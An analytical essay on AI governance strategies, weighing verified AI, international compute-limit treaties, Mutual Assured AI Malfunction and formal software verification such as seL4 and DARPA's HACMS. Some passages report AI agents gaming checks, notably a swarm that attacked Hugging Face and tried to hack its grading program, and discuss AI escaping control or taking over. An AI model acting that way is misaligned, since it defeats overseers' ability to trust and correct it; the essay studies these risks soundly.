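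AI progress upset this plan before much of it could happen. In November 2025 Dalrymple told ARIA that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He already thought he would probably reject every applicant for the machine-learning work. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, Dalrymple quickly agreed, as did the chief executive. The £18 million set aside for the team went to the programme's mathematical tools instead.

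ARIA then cancelled the next round of funding for applications in physical systems and concentrated on cybersecurity. Existing projects continued, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, whose researchers had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. But the cancelled work would have produced much of the evidence that the theory of change depended on. The machine-learning team was supposed to show that verified controllers could compete with ordinary ones, and the applications were supposed to show that organisations would pay for them. Without these demonstrations, it is harder to persuade a sceptical government that verified AI would yield 6 per cent of unconstrained AI's value, let alone 17 per cent.

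Ammann took over in April 2026 (ARIA, 2026). The following month, she said she was turning to resilience because a timely consensus had become less likely. Her judgement is about politics and timing, so it doesn't refute the game theory, which is only about what rational players would do if they held certain beliefs.

Faster AI progress could shorten the years of restraint by making verified AI arrive sooner, because more capable AI can write more of the proofs. But it also leaves less time to agree on restraint. The model gives the players no deadline, while in reality they have to see the evidence, believe it and reach an agreement before someone builds a dangerous agent. Faster progress also increases the number of people who must agree, especially if developers release dangerous AI models openly.

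Ammann still hopes to change what people believe is possible. In her thesis, she looks for applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and she expects successful demonstrations to influence the people who work on AI safety, governance and standards. She says this kind of influence "compounds slowly but durably". MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, still lists coordination between multiple stakeholders among her interests. But resilience work can go ahead without an agreement on restraint, and slow influence may come too late to help with an agreement that was needed early.

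The new strategy also changes who benefits. The machine-learning work was to be done in a secure facility, which would have allowed careful decisions about who could license it. Those decisions could in principle have favoured those who accepted restraint. The mathematical tools, however, are open source. In the November interview, he hoped that frontier AI companies would use them to train their next models, because a proof checker gives a model feedback that is much harder to cheat than ordinary software tests. This could make everyone's software safer whether or not they accept restraint, so it gives AI companies no new incentive to stop building general agents.

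## The view that binding restraints must come first

On this view, governments have to stop people from building unverified general agents before verified AI can make anyone safe, because even if nine out of ten AI developers switch to verified systems, the tenth can still cause an irreversible catastrophe. People who hold this view don't object to verified AI, and some want much more of it. But while Dalrymple hoped that the promise of good verified systems would persuade rivals to accept restraint, they expect someone to build a catastrophic agent before that happens.

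### One unsafe developer is enough

Suppose each of ten developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing an agent that causes an irreversible catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 40 per cent. It falls to about 23 per cent if five developers switch to perfectly safe systems, and to 5 per cent if nine do. The nine can't lower the remaining risk by improving their own certificates, so they have to defend themselves against the tenth developer or stop it.

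Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that defence won't be enough. They have drafted a full treaty against superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They accept that people may eventually secure every critical computer system, but expect AI that can attack those systems to arrive first. They also think AI will almost certainly lead to at least one catastrophic technology that is too difficult to defend against, and give biological weapons as a possible example. A government that relies on defence alone has to assume this prediction is wrong, though nobody can test it yet.

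Scher and colleagues don't think an ordinary arms-control treaty would be enough either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear-armed states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built the bomb. Scher and colleagues consider one superintelligence as dangerous as a large thermonuclear war, so a treaty that failed to stop four countries from building one would be useless. They don't claim that disaster is certain, but many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, and regulators of nuclear plants already require precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

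Competition makes it harder for developers to be careful. In the personal essay *The Three Filters*, Amadori, an employee of ControlAI, argues that developers in a race skip safety work a little at a time, because each step gives an advantage and no single step seems likely to decide between success and catastrophe. For example, two rivals might have even chances of winning and each think that losing would be as bad as a catastrophe. If one skips a month of checks, its chance of winning rises by five percentage points and the risk of a catastrophe that destroys both rises by one point, so it skips them. The other does the same, which makes their chances even again but leaves the risk two points higher. After ten rounds, the risk is twenty points higher and neither rival is closer to winning.

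Building a world model and finding proofs would take much longer than a month, so a developer in this position would skip them early. Customers might not object. Amadori expects companies to make AI only safe enough that people will use it. A programmer will tolerate an AI that cheats on tests if the cheating is usually caught, and a chief executive may tolerate one that breaks the law if the fines are smaller than the profits. Few such customers would pay for a proof about a disaster that has never happened. Airlines pay for certified aircraft because regulators won't let them fly any other kind.

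Amadori also argues that technical success could lead to war or dictatorship. If one country builds a very powerful AI that provably follows its government's instructions, its rival has no reason to feel safer, because the proof doesn't show that the government means well. Amadori expects a superpower that is losing such a race to attack, and expects the winner to be able to take permanent control of everyone else. This is a weak argument against verified bounded AI, since a certified grid controller doesn't threaten another country. It is much stronger against a system that can find and disable other people's data centres, which the active form of defence would require.

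### A treaty led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, in charge through an Executive Council that other powerful states might join later. The council could make new decisions only by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

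The draft's main limits are on how much computing can be used to train a model. They are set separately for new models and for further training, or post-training, of models that existed before the agreement.

| Computing used in the run (FLOP) | New model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Needs approval | Banned |
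| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. That limit is deliberately low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the leading edge in August 2025, used about three times the limit. By then developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Many of these are openly available, so governments can't take them back, but they can try to prevent anyone from improving them on a large scale. For a run that needs approval, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the site and agree in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list.

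Limits on computing would soon fail if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. The draft therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on spreading a training run across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they hope to keep the harm small by restricting only a narrow range of work. They also think inspectors could check compliance, partly because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical.

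A lot of AI would stay legal, including existing chatbots, which would run on chips that inspectors monitor. The draft encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and robots for specific tasks, and the technical body could let a project like a self-driving car exceed even the upper limit. Verified bounded AI would mostly fall within these permitted uses. But a proof would not automatically exempt a system from the limits. The developer of a certified general agent would still need an exception to train it above 10²⁴, and an uncertified system for reading X-rays might get one more easily. Access to AI is also an incentive to join, because only members could own large clusters of AI chips.

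The agreement has no end date, and its proponents think the halt might have to last for decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting it. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the task of making an AI pursue the goals people intend. Experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods work for superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems. A cautious project under global monitoring would then build the superintelligence. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The list does not include formal guarantees, though a convincing proof could help meet the first two conditions.

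These conditions leave a lot undecided, including how many years are enough and whose agreement counts. The council acts by consensus, so either power could refuse to relax the limits even after the other thinks the conditions have been met. A government that suspects the halt will never end has less reason to accept it. The authors acknowledge that the political will for the full treaty didn't exist when they wrote, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as joint declarations and hotlines between officials.

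### Aguirre's compute caps and tool AI

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes looser limits on computing and a larger role for verified AI. He would cap the total computing behind any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the upper limit in the treaty draft and more than any developer had used when he wrote in March 2025. He would also cap a system's speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100 chips, because people can't supervise something that thinks much faster than they do. Aguirre compares supervising such a system to running a company in which everyone else works at a hundred times your speed.

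He intends the caps to prevent superintelligence, but he doesn't expect them to stop general agents that match human experts. For those agents, he relies mainly on licences and on making developers strictly liable for harm. The strictest rules would apply to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence.

Before any treaty, he wants the United States and China each to conclude that building superintelligence would be against its own interests. An agreement would then assure each that the other isn't cheating. He points out that armies have chosen not to create cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, while attempts to keep great powers from a technology they badly want have a poor record. This is a sensible starting point for a treaty, but it makes the whole plan depend on persuading both governments that superintelligence would harm even the country that builds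 it.

Aguirre's plan is easier to accept than the treaty draft but leaves more danger in place. Developers could lawfully train much more capable agents, and because he doesn't propose a general ban on research, the cap would weaken as methods improve. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general AI improved as quickly, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP five years from now could achieve what would take about 10²⁹ FLOP today. Aguirre mainly wants the cap to gain time, and he accepts that it may have to be lowered and may eventually become irrelevant.

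In that time, people would build tool AI, systems that stay under human control because they don't combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. One example is AlphaFold, which needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4. Aguirre thinks people who limit themselves to such tools might lose surprisingly little of what they want from AI.

Aguirre wants guarantees for AI tools that act by themselves. He defines a guarantee as a probability that something happens, together with a reason to believe that number. He hopes that developers can eventually prove formally that, for instance, a person can always shut a program down. During the restraint, developers of the most capable systems would need quantitative guarantees to get a licence to start building. Verification might later allow people to build a general AI that they can control, but he would leave the decision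 whether to build one to a worldwide public discussion.

In ARIA's model, verified AI has to be valuable enough to make restraint attractive. Aguirre also reverses this economic argument of Dalrymple's, since a legal cap on the size of neural networks would remove verified AI's strongest competitor. A system made of many parts that people can understand, such as the Open Agency Architecture, may take more engineering than one enormous neural network, but it becomes the more practical choice if the law rules out the enormous network. This seems to me the best reason for putting restraint first, because verified AI doesn't have to win any customers beforehand. It doesn't explain why a government would accept the restraint, though, and for that Aguirre relies on fear of what superintelligence would do.

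Aguirre contrasts his plan with *A Narrow Path*, a proposal to send all work on the most advanced AI through a single international body. He says it relies on outright prohibitions where he would use graduated rules. He endorses it too, but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan. The difference is large because private companies could keep competing under Aguirre's caps, while the single body would take over the most advanced work.

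### Who has to stop, and for how long?

How many countries must take part depends on how much time the restraint must provide. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't restrain anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, and would then need more time to reach superintelligence. A two-country halt might therefore last long enough to replace the most vulnerable software in hospitals and power grids, but not to do research that takes decades.

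These estimates may overstate how quickly the followers would catch up. Developers behind the frontier learn from the leaders' published work and buy chips from the same few suppliers, so a halt that covered research and chip sales would slow them too. But if research continued elsewhere, threefold improvements each year would let a developer with a thousandth of the leaders' computing power match today's best systems in a little over six years. A long restraint therefore has to cover developers who are far behind the frontier when it begins.

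If the necessity argument is right, restraint must eventually cover everyone who could build a dangerous agent, but it doesn't follow that every country has to agree to it. One company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Aguirre thinks governments could verify compliance with his caps through a handful of large companies like these. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China either to bring the remaining developers in or to hold them back.

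A temporary halt might also be enough. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially, though they wouldn't rely on it. The benefit would depend largely on what people do during the pause. If governments limit only training and research continues at the same rate, developers would need less than one two-hundredth as much computing by the end as they did at the start, so many more of them could join the race. The world would be in a better position if engineers used the five years to secure the most important computer systems, or if governments also restricted the research.

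Dalrymple's agreement was temporary too. Both he and the supporters of a halt want a period in which states allow only AI that they have reason to think safe, but they differ about when it should start. Dalrymple wanted scientists to agree first that verified AI and the defences were achievable. Scher and colleagues want to start before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, its owner could cause a catastrophe just by running it, and inspectors would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it.

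That moment may be close or may already have passed. The treaty draft assumes that models from before the agreement are safe to run, and its assessment in August 2025 was that those models weren't obviously able to speed up AI research by much. Models have improved considerably since then, so a treaty signed now might need the more intrusive controls as well.

On this view, restraint has to come before dangerous agents are built, but useful verified AI tools could arrive even before a treaty. Amadori would accept help from weaker AI in monitoring an agreement, and Aguirre expects AI tools to help people govern more powerful systems.

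### Would a halt also stop work on verification?

Guaranteed-safe AI depends on strong models to find proofs and draft world models, so a halt might freeze the research that could eventually make the halt unnecessary. Under the treaty draft, researchers could still use existing models to search for proofs. With approval, they could also train an existing model further, up to 10²³ FLOP. Inventing new training methods would be harder, because the draft restricts methods that significantly improve general-purpose AI, and a method that makes a model much better at proving theorems may also make it better at reasoning in general. The technical body would have to decide whether the restriction applies to each project.

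Scher and colleagues answer a related objection, that a short pause would be enough if AI could do the alignment research itself. They reply that the first general AI systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that people may not be able to trust their work. Trust hardly matters for proofs, because a small checking program will reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it. The concern is more serious for world models and specifications, where the checker can miss a mistake. It would therefore make sense for a treaty to exempt proof search and be much stricter about AI that writes the models on which the proofs depend.

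A halt could even make work on verification safer. Amadori argues that progress in AI safety usually makes AI more capable as well. Training models on human feedback, for example, improved their alignment but, in Amadori's view, improved their capabilities much more. ARIA's proof tools could have the same effect if the leading companies use them to train their next models. Under a halt, those companies could still use the tools to check software, but not to train a larger general agent.

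These restraints would hinder the most ambitious plans the most. If Kolly and Segerie are right that an AI able to write the Open Agency Architecture's world model could already begin to improve itself, the treaty would forbid the system that the architecture needs, at least until the council granted an exception or the world was ready for a monitored project. Aguirre's higher cap would leave more room to build both that system and the kind of agent that the restraint is meant to prevent.

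## The view that restraints are unworkable or harmful

Many people who fear advanced AI don't want stability to depend on an international agreement. Some expect careful companies to build general agents that can defend everyone else. Some rely on rival states being able to sabotage each other's projects. Others fear the authority that would enforce a ban. Few of them reject every rule, and some want strict domestic laws or tight controls on chips, but they don't think the world has to wait for a treaty.

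### Defence by aligned general agents

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that developers can build it safely. He thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, examine its inner workings and hold it back when something looks wrong, and he rejects the idea that this risk is a fixed probability. He also expects well-built systems to be among the best defences against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously.

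An aligned general agent could both look for flaws in hospital software and help design a vaccine. Nobody would have to write a world model for each task, so defenders could move much faster than with verified AI, but they would have to trust the agent without a proof that it is safe.

Amodei hopes that good practices will spread through what he calls a race to the top. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This could work on companies that compete for the same engineers, but it gives a military laboratory much less reason to change.

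According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei says self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. He wants a law that makes developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. He also wants regulators to be able to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

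The same argument applies to a company in another country, and here Amodei relies mainly on staying ahead. Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in AI to shape its rules, and he would keep the controls on chip exports to China. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that began the series, also proposed coordinating with authoritarian governments, but only "to the extent this is possible".

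The lead may be too short for this. In September Amodei thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Yet he estimates, in a passage that appears in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the leaders slow down and their rivals don't, they can delay a given capability by at most the length of their lead before a rival gets there first, whether they slow slightly for years or stop completely for months. Export controls might lengthen the lead, and rivals who copy the leaders would slow down too. Otherwise, Amodei needs China's cooperation to get more than a year.

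The agents may also be misaligned, as Amodei acknowledges. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, unprompted, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program grading their work. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

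The commentator Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to assume that careful operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, and that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Zvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but that success is weak evidence about agents far more capable than the people checking them.

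Alignment may also need constant enforcement. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that people lose leverage over AI as it becomes more capable, because it depends less on what they supply and they can do less to punish it. People's safety then depends on the AI being aligned, which lasts only as long as somebody reliably sanctions misaligned variants. If this is right, even after a company builds one generation of trustworthy agents, someone must still find and stop the untrustworthy ones, including those abroad.

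Verified AI could reduce the trust this strategy requires. A general agent could write new software for a power grid and a proof for the engineers to check. A gatekeeper could limit the commands the agent sends to machines, but not the effect of what the agent says to people. Where these checks don't apply, the strategy succeeds only if alignment holds as agents improve, careful developers stay ahead, and their agents can defend against attacks as fast as other agents invent them.

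### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) assumes that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence. The rival might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to find the other powers' nuclear submarines or shoot down their missiles, and could then dictate terms. The other powers therefore have a reason to disable the project in either case, and a state that expects this has less reason to begin. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

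MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. But MAIM works by prevention, because the sabotage has to happen before the project succeeds.

States would begin with espionage. They could then sabotage a project covertly, for instance by having an insider tamper with the training data so that the finished model performs badly. If that failed, they could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state would struggle to protect itself. Building a data centre underground could take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

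They mainly want to deter an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. In its simplest form, their alternative, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), needs no treaty, only a shared understanding of what would happen to anyone who tried to dominate. A more stable form would resemble arms control, with states agreeing not to fortify their data centres, explaining in advance how they would escalate, and accepting inspections. They might even install joint off-switches. The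 standoff would eventually end in a slow recursion, with AI developing better AI under multilateral supervision and an agreement to share the benefits. The main disagreement with those who want a treaty first is that Hendrycks and colleagues think states will keep an agreement only if they already face a credible threat.

Their strategy also includes nonproliferation, because deterrence works only on people who have something to lose. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. A similar group with a capable AI might make a far worse weapon, and threatening its data centres would do little to deter it if it was using a stolen model. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect defence to solve this, since a virus can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure, and operators of critical infrastructure may leave software flaws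 unfixed for years. They would therefore track advanced AI chips, keep them from terrorists and small rogue states, and protect the files that contain dangerous models. The great powers would impose these restraints mainly on others.

Verified AI could help with the inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine a project's code on site and report only whether the code complies. A proof might assure the host that the inspector can't leak anything else. It would be harder to prove to the other side that the host can't deceive the inspector, because that proof would need a model of everything the host might do.

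Verified software could also undermine MAIM by making data centres too hard to hack. States would then have to either accept a rival's AI project or bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend protecting models against well-financed terrorists, but not to the standard needed to keep out the most capable states. People who want verified defences would secure everything, including the important AI projects that MAIM requires the great powers to leave vulnerable to one another.

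### Can states see a project and stop it in time?

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that states can see each other's AI projects well enough, since satellites can photograph a missile silo but not a better training method. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the difficulty of measuring AI power is also a cause of war. Two states might each expect to win, and one might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems.

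The recursion may be hard to recognise. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's model Claude already writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its systems. A foreign intelligence service would have to tell a laboratory where AI does most of the research from one where AI does all of it. David Abecassis, a co-author of the treaty draft, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks, which would leave little time to respond.

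In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that sabotage would deter as reliably as nuclear retaliation. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, add that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack. Suppose sabotage succeeds nine times in ten and the target loses only its AI programme. Racing then still offers a one-in-ten chance of winning, and a state that fails is no worse off than if it had stopped. To deter racing, failure has to carry a further penalty greater than one-ninth of the value of winning. Threats against other targets could add that penalty, but they also make war more likely.

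Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Inspections and clear warnings would at least reduce the chance of a mistaken attack. They say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that states could agree on earlier limits if that warning came too late. Deterrence also doesn't need exact limits. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive that is. Even if a state kept racing, the threat of sabotage would force it to spend money on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

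MAIM's defenders are right that states would spy on and threaten each other without it. This answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that sabotage would remove it. Covert sabotage may also fail as a warning, because the target may mistake a failed training run for bad luck and start again. For deterrence to work, outsiders must recognise the dangerous project early, set it back substantially without provoking a wider war, and keep the necessary chips away from anyone they can't deter.

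### The fear of concentrated power

Other critics are more afraid of the people who would enforce a restraint. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, attacked Amodei's proposed law for this reason. He says Amodei explains at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. He also expects that only companies with "armies of lawyers" could comply with the rules, and that those companies would end up writing them and keeping newcomers out. Le Pogam was discussing an American law, but a global authority would give its officials even more power, and a company that objected would have no other country to move to.

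Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious of incumbents, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it. But Karpf supports regulation and objects to letting the industry police itself. The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the same proposal an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". A country that is behind may see safety rules proposed by the leader as a permanent disadvantage.

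A restraint also delays any benefits of the forbidden systems. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right about the timeline, a halt lasting decades could leave a great many people to die of diseases that AI would have cured. Fewer would die if narrow systems could make most of the same discoveries, and the treaty draft would still allow those systems.

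Those who favour restraint answer that an unrestrained race would concentrate power more than restraints would. The winner might be able to dominate every other country. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI that escaped control might also dominate the world. Supporters of the treaty draft admit that it opens some paths to authoritarian rule, but think the present course opens more. The draft would also divide authority by giving the United States and China each a veto.

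Amodei raises a similar concern about limits in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He would let a government block models only over four named dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism. He worries about governments as well as companies, because a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse.

The comparison with the race is persuasive if someone would otherwise win the race, but less so to people who, like Buterin, hope that widely shared defences will prevent anyone from dominating. The two vetoes also protect only the United States and China from each other, leaving a third country exposed to any arrangement that suits both.

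Verified AI could limit the enforcers' power to some extent. A monitoring program might be proven to reveal nothing about a company except whether a training run had exceeded the agreed limit. Open-source proof tools could help small companies meet the same standard as large ones, unless the world models they needed were too expensive to build. But somebody would still choose the limit and could change it later. To reject restraint altogether, critics have to show that the danger is small, or that defences can contain it without an enforcing authority. If neither is true, their objection is a reason to divide and limit that authority's power.

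### Where the four views part

The four views disagree about values, but also about several matters of fact:

- whether verified software can keep an unconstrained agent out of hospitals, power grids and other critical systems
- whether a rule can separate dangerous general agents from useful AI, and keep doing so as methods improve
- whether inspectors or spies can find a forbidden project early enough to stop it
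- whether access to safe AI is valuable enough to make states and companies give up the alternative
- whether sanctions or sabotage can stop a holdout without causing a war
- whether rivals can build safe AI together without giving one group control of it
- whether liability, licensing and government purchasing can slow dangerous development without a treaty

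## Can formally verified software protect critical infrastructure from unconstrained AI?

Software is the strongest case for verified defence. Engineers have had more than fifteen years to see how formally verified software performs in use, which provides some evidence on whether it could keep an unconstrained agent out of a power grid or a water system.

### What it means to prove software correct

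Testers run a program on some of its possible inputs and check the results. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing all of them at a billion a second would take almost 600 years. A proof covers every input at once, by working out what each instruction does to whatever it receives. Logicians write the claim as

{P} program {Q},

meaning that if condition P is true before the program runs, condition Q is true afterwards.

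The best-known example of formally verified software is seL4, a microkernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls which parts of memory each program may use. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the theorems seL4's developers had to prove, about an operation that swaps two access permissions. The theorem guarantees that if the kernel contains no dangling pointers before a swap, it contains none afterwards. Dangling pointers are references to something that is no longer there, and attackers can often exploit them. An expert proved the theorem in three steps, but seL4 has around 20,000 theorems and lemmas.

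Let A be the set of behaviours that the kernel's specification allows, C the set that its source code can produce, and B the set that the machine code can produce. For some versions of seL4, the developers have proved that

B ⊆ C ⊆ A.

Researchers have proved that no behaviour in the specification, A, lets one program change another's data without permission. A covers everything the machine code can do, so the machine code can't allow this either. Ammann used the same reasoning for models of the physical world, but a program and its specification are both mathematical objects. People can therefore prove that the specification covers the program's behaviour, though the proof doesn't extend to the physical chip.

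seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers take on trust. They assume that the hardware works as their model predicts, and that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. They also assume that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. Their proof that secrets don't leak leaves out timing, so an attacker might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

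The seL4 project reports no functional defect in its kernel's verified code since it finished the main proof in 2009, although it has found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. This is the project's own assessment, but outsiders saw the same pattern in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how John Regehr used randomly generated programs to find 325 bugs in C compilers. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified part of the compiler and in its model of the hardware. Testing that used about six years of processor time found no bugs in the part that the proof covered.

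An attacker who can't break a proof will look for something it leaves out. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, June Andronick warns that to get a verified system, users who download a verified kernel still have to choose a configuration that the proofs cover, set it up correctly and verify the other critical components.

### The cost of a proof before AI

The seL4 team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel and 11 proving it correct, plus another nine improving their tools. For about 10,000 lines of code, this comes to roughly four lines per expert per working day. Published counts of the proof range from just over 100,000 lines to 480,000, so each line of code needed somewhere between ten and fifty lines of proof. Fisher and colleagues compared several verified systems:

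| Software | Size in lines | Person-years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 | 227 processor cycles to pass a message, against 206 for an unverified rival |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 of code and proof | 3 | Its output runs 7 to 12 per cent slower than that of an ordinary compiler with optimisation on |
| CertiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 | Less than twice as slow on most tests |
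| Quark web browser | 5,500 of code and proof | 0.5 | 24 per cent slower |

CompCert took less work to verify than seL4, partly because it is easy to say what a compiler should do. A compiler's output has to mean the same as its input, while a full description of what a kernel should do runs to thousands of lines. At seL4's rate, proving a million-line system correct would take 1,100 person-years, and according to a 2006 study, there were fewer than 5,000 experts worldwide.

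Nobody needs to verify everything, though. If the kernel reliably keeps programs apart, engineers can prove the critical ones and let the rest fail.

### DARPA's hacking tests

About a decade ago, DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried formally verified software on vehicles through its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Researchers started with an open-source quadcopter, then applied their methods to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two people. Other teams worked on ground vehicles.

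A red team of professional hackers first had six weeks of unrestricted access to the original vehicles, their documents and their source code. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and took control of the quadcopter in flight. The researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software. They proved that the new version was free of memory errors and would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. The red team got another six weeks with all the source code but failed to break in. The quadcopter had lost some features, including about a fifth of its satellite navigation.

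The second phase is more relevant to infrastructure because the researchers kept some unverified software. They ran seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer and used it to separate the verified control software from an ordinary Linux system that ran the camera. DARPA gave the red team administrator rights on the Linux side. The team destroyed the camera software in mid-flight but couldn't break out of the Linux side or disrupt the flight. They also failed against the helicopter, whose safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

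In the third phase, the researchers added a verified limit on where the helicopter could fly. Malware could not take the helicopter outside this zone, whether a dishonest maintenance worker loaded the malware or it arrived on an infected camera.

These are the best reported results for verified software under attack, but they come from people who helped run the programme. (By November 2025 Kathleen Fisher, who led it, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.) DARPA assumed that the hardware was correct and limited the red team to remote attacks in the early tests. It chose remote attacks because an attacker can use the same one against many systems at once, whereas physical attacks on that scale would take far more resources.

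### How AI has changed the cost

AI has greatly reduced the work of proving software correct. GPT-4 could prove only 27 per cent of a selection of seL4 theorems. In February 2026 Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that a model small enough to run on local computers had proved 52 per cent of a larger set. The following month He and colleagues reached 77.6 per cent on another benchmark, where an earlier system had reached less than 10 per cent. Their model suggests the next step of a proof and a proof assistant tries it. Other tools repair failed steps and abandon approaches that have a counterexample. When experts worked with the system, it cut their proof-writing effort by 71 per cent on average. If the same saving applied to all of seL4, the 11 person-years would fall to about three.

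In these experiments, people had already stated the theorems and written the supporting definitions. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) found that models like Claude Opus 4.5 could prove most individual functions correct once somebody had specified them well, but found no evidence that they were good at breaking down a whole project's goal into the right specifications.

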